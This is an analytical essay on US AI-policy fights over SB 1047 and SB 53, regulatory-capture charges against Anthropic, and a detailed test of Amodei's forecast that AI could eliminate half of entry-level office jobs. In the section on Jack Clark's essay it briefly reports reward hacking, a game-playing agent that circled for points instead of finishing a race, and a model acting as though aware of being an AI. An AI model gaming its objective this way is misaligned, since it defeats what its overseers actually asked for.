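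Better drafting could not solve the problem that people can remove an open model's safeguards. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip them from a leading model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was not reasonable care, whatever safeguards it came with. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that small companies have advanced models only because bigger ones give them away, and that developers would naturally stop doing so if they were liable for other people's misuse. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of criticism from the technology lobby Chamber of Progress, quotes the policy researcher Jon Askonas on developers left at "the mercy of regulators".

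The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the models are. If an open model could help someone kill thousands of people, the law was meant to prevent its release. The developer of a model that couldn't do this would probably win in court, but might withhold it rather than risk a lawsuit, and everyone would lose a useful free model.

### The companies and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI wanted Congress, not the states, to make such rules. *Lies and deception*, a commentary hostile to the campaign against the bill, criticizes OpenAI's letter for offering few arguments against the bill itself and relying on the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. After winning several amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Musk said California should probably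 pass the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in his message to the state senate he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill used size to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

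Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's. The firm said the bill would reach too many small companies, whereas Newsom said it paid too little attention to small models. A law that answered his objection would regulate some of the companies the campaign wanted to protect. His stated reasons may not have been decisive, and Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* attributes the veto to political and industry pressure. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for averting a "tremendous risk" to California's position. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors said Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails.

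After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Wiener drew on their report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. It contains no annual audit, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a risky model. In his announcement, published by the California Senate, Wiener presented it as turning the companies' voluntary promises into law so that they would compete on equal terms.

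### Clark's fear and Sacks's charge

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay that set off a quarrel with the White House. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but wrote that turning on the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature" instead of a pile of clothes. He described himself as "deeply afraid".

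One of Clark's reasons was that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. Another was an OpenAI experiment that he and Amodei had described in 2016, in which software steering a boat in a video game never finished the race because it scored more points by driving in circles, even as it hit walls and caught fire. He also said that AI systems were writing some of the code for their successors, though they were not yet improving themselves. He added that his argument didn't depend on whether they were conscious.

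These examples support the claim that developers can't fully predict or control what they build. They are much weaker evidence that this will end in disaster, and Clark gave no probability or date for one. His demands were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, child safety and badly aligned systems.

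David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

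In the essay, Clark predicted a public crisis and argued that governments should already have the companies' data when it came. In making that argument, he observed that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit a crisis, and therefore as support for Sacks.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) answered the charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He wrote that he preferred a single national standard but that Congress was moving too slowly. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. A majority that large makes it hard to hold one company principally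 responsible for the states' freedom to regulate.

His weakest argument was that Anthropic would not harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them are its customers. The regulatory-capture argument is about start-ups that train their own models and may become Anthropic's rivals, not those that buy access to its model.

Amodei and Sacks were still arguing in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei posted a long defence of Anthropic on X after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Sacks, by then out of government, replied by comparing any AI regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that American models would wait in line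 for testing and approval while China's would not. That objection applies to licensing or prior approval. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a company to get permission before releasing a model, though under SB 1047 it might have faced legal action over the release afterwards.

### Does fear serve the largest companies?

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an idea known as regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, applied it to AI in June 2023, when he compared some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere believers campaigned for it. The current argument is that regulation has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and safety tests, which a large company can spread over more revenue. Strict rules therefore weaken its smaller rivals, which gives the company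 a reason to frighten politicians into passing them.

The part of the argument about costs is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 million, but only 0.03% at Anthropic, based on its annualised revenue of $7 billion in October 2025. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

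However, a rule can weaken small rivals only if it applies to them. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like SB 53's, the same $2 million could never exceed 0.4% of a regulated company's revenue, and most start-ups would pay nothing. This exemption puts the largest companies at a slight disadvantage, but they could still gain, since a growing company might hesitate to cross the threshold or a later legislature might lower it. Rules also cost less for a company that already follows them. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 probably required less new work from it than from a large rival without one.

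Altman's proposal of May 2023 fits the argument best. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Licensing would protect existing companies far more than a duty to publish documents would, because newcomers would need permission to start. Altman said at the same hearing that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. But a licence required only at the frontier would still hinder anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI.

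There is much less evidence for the last step, that large companies therefore promote fear. Obsolete reviewed public statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies up to late 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he had never worried about the technology. In 2014, Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Meta would do harm. If fear of AI brought these companies useful regulation, they should have welcomed that fear.

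OpenAI has repeatedly resisted binding rules, which weakens the argument even if its defenders limit it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the extinction statement. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, telling them that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then took the remark back. The company also opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with his licensing proposal two years earlier.

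OpenAI may well want rules that it has helped to write, preferably federal ones. But nearly every company prefers favourable laws, so it doesn't follow that the warnings are a tactic.

Anthropic fits the argument better, because it both issues warnings and supports regulation. But the rules it supported apply to Anthropic and exempt smaller companies, and its most important change to SB 1047 made the bill easier on large developers. That change looks like ordinary corporate self-interest, but it meant asking for weaker enforcement, while the argument predicts that Anthropic would want the strictest possible rules.

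Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, lists incentives for doomsaying in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, including the wish to burden competitors and the hope of selling help with regulatory compliance. But he cautions that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about what a policy would do. Opponents of regulation could also be suspected of self-interest, since Andreessen Horowitz profits when the start-ups it backs avoid costs, and it later helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws.

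Even if every step of the argument were true, it would bear more on how to design rules than on whether to have them. Kahn compares AI to San Francisco's restaurants. Large chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison makes regulation look slightly better than it should, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But high training costs would keep most newcomers out even without regulation, and Amodei says AI tends to concentrate economic power for this reason.

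### Defeat by China and cures that arrive too late

Opponents of regulation often accuse the other side of relying on frightening stories, but they tell such stories too. They warn that the United States will lose to China and that people will die waiting for treatments that AI could have discovered.

The China scenario is usually a conditional warning. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also urged listeners to ask whether safety rules that a large company asks for serve the public or the company. Vance did not say how to judge whether regulation is "excessive", a weakness his warning shares with Amodei's later "if managed poorly".

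For the warning to be right, American rules must slow American companies, Chinese companies must overtake them, and China must use its lead to dominate other countries, and each step needs its own evidence. In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", but this was before any law like SB 1047 existed, so regulation can't have been the cause. Kahn adds that some of China's rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. Amodei accepts that losing to China would be a disaster, but in his October 2025 statement he argued that selling American chips to Chinese data centres was a far greater danger than one state law.

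SB 53, which sets state disclosure rules, has been in force since January 2026. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. The rules have evidently not crippled Anthropic, a company they were meant to bind. This is a small test, and it provides little evidence about start-ups or about how a law as demanding as SB 1047 would have worked.

Marc Andreessen stated the lives-lost scenario most starkly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". His earlier essay for a16z had described developing and spreading AI as "a moral obligation". The manifesto's prediction is unhedged and unconditional, but it gives no date or number of deaths. Since no one can count the patients a non-existent system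 would have saved, the prediction is about as hard to refute as the claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction.

The scenario shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because delays in medicine do kill people. Cancer causes roughly 10 million deaths a year worldwide. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of them, and a rule postponed that by six months, about 500,000 more people would die. But this estimate holds only if AI produces the treatments, if slower AI development would delay them even though new drugs also need years of trials, and if the rule would delay the relevant systems. SB 1047 would not have covered AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its training used a tiny fraction of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The general-purpose models that might one day design treatments are more likely to fall under such rules.

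People who believe in extinction risk can do the same kind of calculation. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that led to 500,000 deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by just over 0.006 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, or say with any confidence how many deaths AI will prevent. Both sides' results depend almost entirely on their assumptions, because a guess multiplied by an enormous number of lives produces a large result.

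Opponents of regulation seldom give a probability for either scenario. They therefore avoid the charge of false precision that critics make against p(doom), but no one can score their forecasts. The lives-lost scenario holds only if the companies' most optimistic promises are true. In August 2026 Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

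## The forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go

Amodei's best-known warning is about jobs, and unlike the China and lives-lost scenarios, it included figures and a timeframe. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was thinking mainly of technology, finance, law and consulting.

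The figures are Axios' paraphrase, so his exact words are not on record. It isn't clear, for example, whether the one to five years applied to the job losses as well as the unemployment rate. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, assumed it applied to both, which is the natural reading. Other outlets altered the claim. Quartz wrote "up to half", which a loss of 5% would satisfy. eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* dropped "white-collar", which extended the claim to kitchen and warehouse work that a chatbot can't do.

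Amodei also expected companies to shift from using AI to help people with their work to having it do the work outright, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Anthropic's data at the time showed people mostly using its models for help. On Claude.ai, the shift had not gone far by January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* cites Anthropic's figures for that month, in which 52% of sampled conversations on the site involved helping a person and 45% involved automating a task. These figures leave out companies that build Claude into their own software, where I would guess automation is more common.

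### How the wording changed

By the autumn Amodei was more careful. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* describes an interview with Anderson Cooper, broadcast on 16 November 2025, in which he kept the window of one to five years but said the scale and timing of job losses were hard to predict. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* repeats the old figures but quotes a milder statement from him, that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there wouldn't be "some significant job impact". A loss much smaller than half would count as significant, and the prediction would not apply if governments acted.

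In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he repeated one of the numbers. In the passage Axios quotes, he wrote that "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". This is more certain than his earlier "could", but "disrupt" is weaker than "wipe out", since AI can disrupt a job without anyone losing it. The sentence gives no unemployment rate. If the five years run from the essay's publication, the deadline also moved from May 2030 to January 2031.

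In the same sentence he wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. He evidently expected employers to take longer to replace people with AI than developers would take to build it. He also argued in the essay that AI would differ from earlier machines, which took over particular tasks while workers moved to others. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which could take over the new tasks too.

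Amodei sounded much more hopeful in May 2026, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive.

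The tenfold figure follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that he also mentioned. If a machine does a fraction p of a job instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, which is 10 times when p is 0.9. Whether this eliminates jobs depends on demand. Suppose lawyers become ten times as productive and their fees fall to a tenth. If clients then buy ten times as much legal work, as many lawyers will be needed as before, but if they buy only five times as much, half as many will be needed.

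Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies the quantity sold by 10^ε, and so multiplies the number of lawyers by 10^(ε − 1). The profession grows if ε is above 1, and shrinks by half if ε is 0.7. The hopeful account of May 2026 and the frightening one of May 2025 can therefore assume the same technology but differ over how much, and how quickly, demand for the work will grow as its price falls. Amodei undercut his own optimism by saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

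A month later, Amodei was gloomier again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" but saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone did, perhaps as "an intrinsic property of the technology". He adds in a footnote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. The essay gives no date, unemployment rate or number of lost jobs.

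Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with plans for three scenarios: unemployment of about 5%, about 10% (which it calls recession-level), and something worse. The company wrote that it could not say how much displacement to expect. It now treated 10% unemployment, the lower end of Amodei's original range, as a contingency to plan for.

Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his mind because of the evidence or found the "bloodbath" story too politically damaging. Neither explanation fits the June essay well, since he returned to the darker view within weeks. He seems to have believed throughout that large job losses are likely enough to prepare for, but to have become less willing to say how large. That may be more honest, but nobody can check the later statements against what happens, so the forecast to test is still the one with figures from May 2025.

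### Would losing half the jobs produce those rates?

The American labour force has about 170 million people. In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.2%, or 7.1 million people. A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed, and 20% would mean about 27 million more.

No official statistic counts entry-level office jobs, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts 62.2% of workers in knowledge work. With 163 million people employed, that is about 101 million jobs. But the category covers management, professional, sales and office occupations, which in official statistics include teachers and shop assistants. Removing a third as a rough correction leaves 68 million. The entry-level share of these jobs is also a guess. The table shows the unemployment rate if half of the entry-level jobs vanished and everyone who lost one kept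 looking for work without finding any.

| Entry-level share of office jobs | Unemployment rate, 101 million office jobs | Unemployment rate, 68 million office jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 13.1% | 10.2% |

The bottom of Amodei's range is therefore possible, but only with a broad definition of office work or a generous definition of entry-level. These losses alone could not raise unemployment to 20%, the top of his range, because entry-level jobs would have to make up 53% of office jobs on the broad count and 79% on the narrow one. To reach 20%, experienced staff would have to lose their jobs too, or the newly unemployed would have to cut their spending so much that other businesses laid people off.

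The assumption that nobody finds other work is also far too pessimistic. In the middle of three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, 2.5% of all workers lose their place in knowledge work by 2030, and 1.8% have moved into another kind of job by then. If the same proportion (72%) found new work in the 20% row of the table, unemployment on the broad count would be 5.9%, not 10.2%. After a larger and faster shock, though, a smaller share would probably find new work.

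Displaced workers who stop looking for work also drop out of the official unemployment rate. If half of the displaced workers in that row stopped looking and the rest stayed unemployed, the rate would be 7.4%. Half of entry-level office jobs could therefore vanish without unemployment getting near 10%, so the two parts of the forecast need separate tests.

### What Anthropic's economists think could happen by 2030

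*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind these scenarios, which treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, each done by people or by capital (which includes AI). As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people in cognitive occupations. Some workers lose their jobs and others are paid less, and the more slowly wages fall, the more jobs are lost. Displaced workers look for new jobs, mostly in occupations that AI doesn't affect directly. This takes time because changing occupations is hard. For example, a software engineer can't easily become an electrician.

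The results for 2030 are below. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) also reports several of them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Employment in knowledge work | little change | down about 4% | down over 20% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

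In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Even then, unemployment only just reaches Amodei's range. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is out of work. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI, because their share of income falls by about a quarter while the economy grows by about a third. Almost all of the extra income goes to owners of capital.

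Anthropic's economists have not refuted their chief executive. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which they say are not predictions. Their model leaves out recessions, financial crises and the loss of demand when unemployed people stop spending, any of which could push unemployment well above 12%. It also treats everyone within a group of occupations as alike, so it can't show what happens to beginners. Some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

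Still, if Amodei thinks 20% is a realistic figure for 2030, he needs to explain how it would happen, and his own company's most drastic scenario doesn't explain it. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use. When the typical answers were fed into the model, it gave a much lower unemployment rate of around 5%. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

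### What would count as failure

The forecast's window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and its fastest version has already proved wrong. The slower versions can be tested by whether the monthly unemployment rate reaches 10% by May 2030.

An unemployment rate of 10% alone won't prove Amodei right, because his claim requires that AI be the main cause. The rate passed 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and another pandemic or a banking crisis could do the same. If AI is the main cause, the losses should be concentrated in occupations where employers use AI heavily.

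Testing the claim about entry-level jobs requires an agreed measure. One possibility is the number of people aged 22 to 25 on company payrolls in the most exposed occupations. If that number in May 2030 is more than half what it was in May 2025, this part of the forecast was wrong. The measure misses people who start office careers later in life, but it would be hard to reinterpret after the fact.

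Low unemployment today is weak evidence that it will still be low in 2030. To reach 10% by the deadline, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 210,000 a month on average from June 2026. But unemployment tends to rise suddenly. In the recession that began in December 2007, it went from 5% to 10% in 22 months. At that speed, a rise that began as late as spring 2028 would still reach 10% in time.

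### What other executives expect

Some technology executives have made forecasts with earlier deadlines. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at computers within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

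Suleyman was talking about tasks, and a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks, as the lawyers' example shows. Even if he is right about what software can do, there might still be as many accountants as before.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee called predictions that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate", according to Morris. American employment was still high in mid-2026, so those predictions look almost certain to be wrong. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in November 2026 that "pretty much all humans on Earth" would very likely become permanently unemployable. He expects AI to match top experts in nearly every field around the end of 2027, but he didn't say when people would become unemployable, so only his date for the technology can be checked.

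Sam Altman has shifted his emphasis several times. In a 2024 essay he imagined a lamplighter amazed by the prosperity of the modern world. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that AI would eliminate customer-support jobs completely, and in February 2026 he said that some employers were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Business Insider's observation that Altman, Amodei and others had begun to talk less about unemployment and more about sharing the gains as their companies prepared to go public. The timing suggests that the plans to go public may have influenced this change, but Amodei's June essay only partly fits the pattern because it warns of enduring job loss.

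Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accepted that AI would change every job and make some obsolete, but argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. He is assuming that demand will grow faster than productivity. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. Yann LeCun sided with Huang, and has argued that people should listen to economists on this subject, not to computer scientists like himself. That advice is sound, but it doesn't settle much because economists also disagree. Korinek and colleagues note that published forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic.

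Dimon gave the historical version of Huang's argument in May 2026, saying that capitalism is good at recreating jobs and that life generally gets better, though "not always if that town loses a factory". That exception matters because an economy can replace every job it loses and still leave many of the people who held those jobs worse off.

### What the labour market shows

So far, the national figures show no sign of mass unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, summarises a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, which reported that unemployment was at a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with jobs was close to its highest in decades.

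National averages could hide a small effect, so McCrory also compared occupations by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. Official data showed that unemployment had not risen more among workers in occupations with more of these tasks. If employers were already replacing office workers on a large scale, this comparison should have shown it.

McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, meaning that a model may do one difficult task well and fail at a related but easier one. In the Labor Department's list of occupations and their tasks, he found no job in which Claude handles every task. People still have to direct the system and catch its mistakes, and those who know a subject well get better results and recover more easily when the model goes wrong. AI therefore makes experienced workers more valuable, at least for now. An earlier Anthropic study, described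 in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026), also found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the work it could do.

McCrory also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year, which can be checked in July 2027. Amodei's forecast allows nearly three more years, so both could be right unless AI pushes unemployment up sharply before July 2027. McCrory works for a company that would benefit from calm about job losses, which is a reason to treat his forecast with caution, but he was also contradicting his own chief executive in public.

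The comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. If employers respond to AI by not hiring beginners, instead of dismissing people, unemployment in the exposed occupations may hardly change. Amodei's warning was mainly about beginners, and McCrory himself noted that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened.

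The best evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, first published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow millions of workers month by month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared how employment changed for different age groups after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By comparing workers within the same firm, they could rule out the possibility that exposed workers simply tended to work for struggling companies.

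The first version found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others. In the August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement", and that finding deserves as much attention as the gap.

A 19% gap means that there were 19% fewer young office workers than there would have been if their employment had followed that of their peers. Much of this could come from hiring that never happened rather than from workers losing their jobs. If, for example, 3 million people in this age group would otherwise have had such jobs, a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 people, or about 0.3% of the labour force. That is too few to show clearly in the national rate, even if none of them found other work. McCrory's reassuring figures and the Stanford gap can therefore both be correct.

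The gap may not be entirely due to AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are done on computers, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the work. In that case, employment of young people in these jobs would have fallen behind even without chatbots. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired many people.

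Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the gap remained when they left out occupations that people can do from home. This is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, though few jobs highly exposed to AI are left after that exclusion. The timing also favours AI as an explanation, because remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened more than two years later. I think AI probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much, because employers didn't adopt AI at random.

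Other figures are less informative. Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by the Miami Herald. Adding 10 million unemployed people would take about 180 times as many. The count depends on employers' stated reasons, so it is likely to be too high if companies blame AI for ordinary cuts, as Altman suggested, and too low if they replace people without saying so. The same article reports that the largest technology companies were hiring nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. That fall matches the size of Amodei's forecast, but it covers only new hires at a few companies and began before AI could do much of a new graduate's work. A Federal Reserve study cited by IBTimes UK found no evidence that AI had caused the general slowdown in job advertisements since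 the pandemic.

All of this makes a very fast collapse unlikely, but much of the evidence that could show whether the effects will be mild or severe doesn't exist yet. In Korinek and colleagues' model, nearly all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027. They write that the muted effects so far are consistent both with AI's impact staying modest and with an early stage of something drastic.

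### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If unemployment stays low, Amodei can also argue that his warning helped prevent the job losses. In remarks quoted by WhatJobs, he said of policymakers, "If they do worry and act, maybe we can prevent it." The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in the 1930s and 1940s that a public forecast can change the behaviour it is about. If economists predict a glut of wheat and farmers plant less, the glut may never come, even though the economists were right to predict it.

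The defence is reasonable in principle, but it makes a forecast untestable unless the forecaster says beforehand which action would change the outcome. "Without intervention" is as vague as Amodei's "if managed poorly", because some government will always have done something about jobs.

The jobs forecast would be testable if Amodei gave two numbers, one for unemployment in 2030 if Congress does nothing and one if it passes particular measures. Those measures would also have to save jobs. Anthropic's framework proposes tax credits for companies that retain and retrain workers when they adopt AI, which might do that. It also proposes longer unemployment benefits, which would help people who had lost their jobs but could hardly explain why forecast job losses had not happened. The tax on AI companies' revenue that Amodei suggested to Axios, at a rate of perhaps 3%, would mostly pay for help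 for people who had already lost their jobs.

The defence doesn't work for at least the first year of the window. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. If governments had done too little by then, their actions can't be why unemployment was still 4.2%. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced $350 million for policy research and a fellowship programme for people early in their careers, but that money was new in June 2026 and comes to about $35 for each of the 10 million people who would have to lose their jobs.

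He could also say that companies prevented the losses by choosing to do more with the same staff, as Anthropic encourages its customers to do. Fortune (2026) reports that he distinguished this from cost-cutting in his January essay and expected the market to produce both eventually. But if companies keep their staff because expansion is more profitable, no warning was needed, and the people who trusted the market were right. Crediting the warning would require evidence that managers changed their plans because of it.

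A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. A manager who reads that half of all junior jobs are about to disappear may stop filling them long before software can do the work. Axios disclosed a small example in the article that carried Amodei's forecast. Its own managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before the company would approve hiring a person for it.

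## How investors, senators and companies took up the mass-unemployment scenario

Just over four months after Amodei gave his forecast to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff cited it in a report that called for a shorter working week and stronger unions. By the following spring, two investors had used mass unemployment as the premise of a story about a stock market crash, and OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund to prepare for upheaval caused by AI.

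### How Sanders's staff arrived at nearly 100 million jobs

Senator Bernie Sanders is the senior opposition member of the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the committee's minority staff, estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. That is equivalent to about 60% of the 163 million people now employed.

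The staff began with O\*NET, a government-sponsored database that had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, to predict how much of each task machines could do in the next ten years: none of it, part of it, all of it with a person still involved, or all of it alone. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, and converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results. For fast food and counter workers, the percentage was 89%, which came to 3.3 million jobs.

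The weakest step is converting tasks to workers, which the staff don't explain. They seem to assume that when machines take over part of an occupation's work, employers respond only by cutting staff. In the previous section's example of lawyers, that would mean clients buy no more legal work however cheap it becomes. The total also leaves out new jobs. It is better read as GPT-4.1's guess at how much of today's work machines could do by 2035 than as a forecast of unemployment.

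The guess itself is also doubtful because it depends heavily on robots. About two-thirds of the losses in the twenty worst-hit occupations are outside offices, in places such as shops, warehouses, restaurants and hospitals. They include the jobs of 61% of janitors and 40% of registered nurses. The Amodei forecast that the staff cite in support was about office work, and there is no reason to think that a language model can predict how good robots will be in 2035. The staff could have repeated the exercise with other models and differently worded questions to see whether the total changed by tens of millions.

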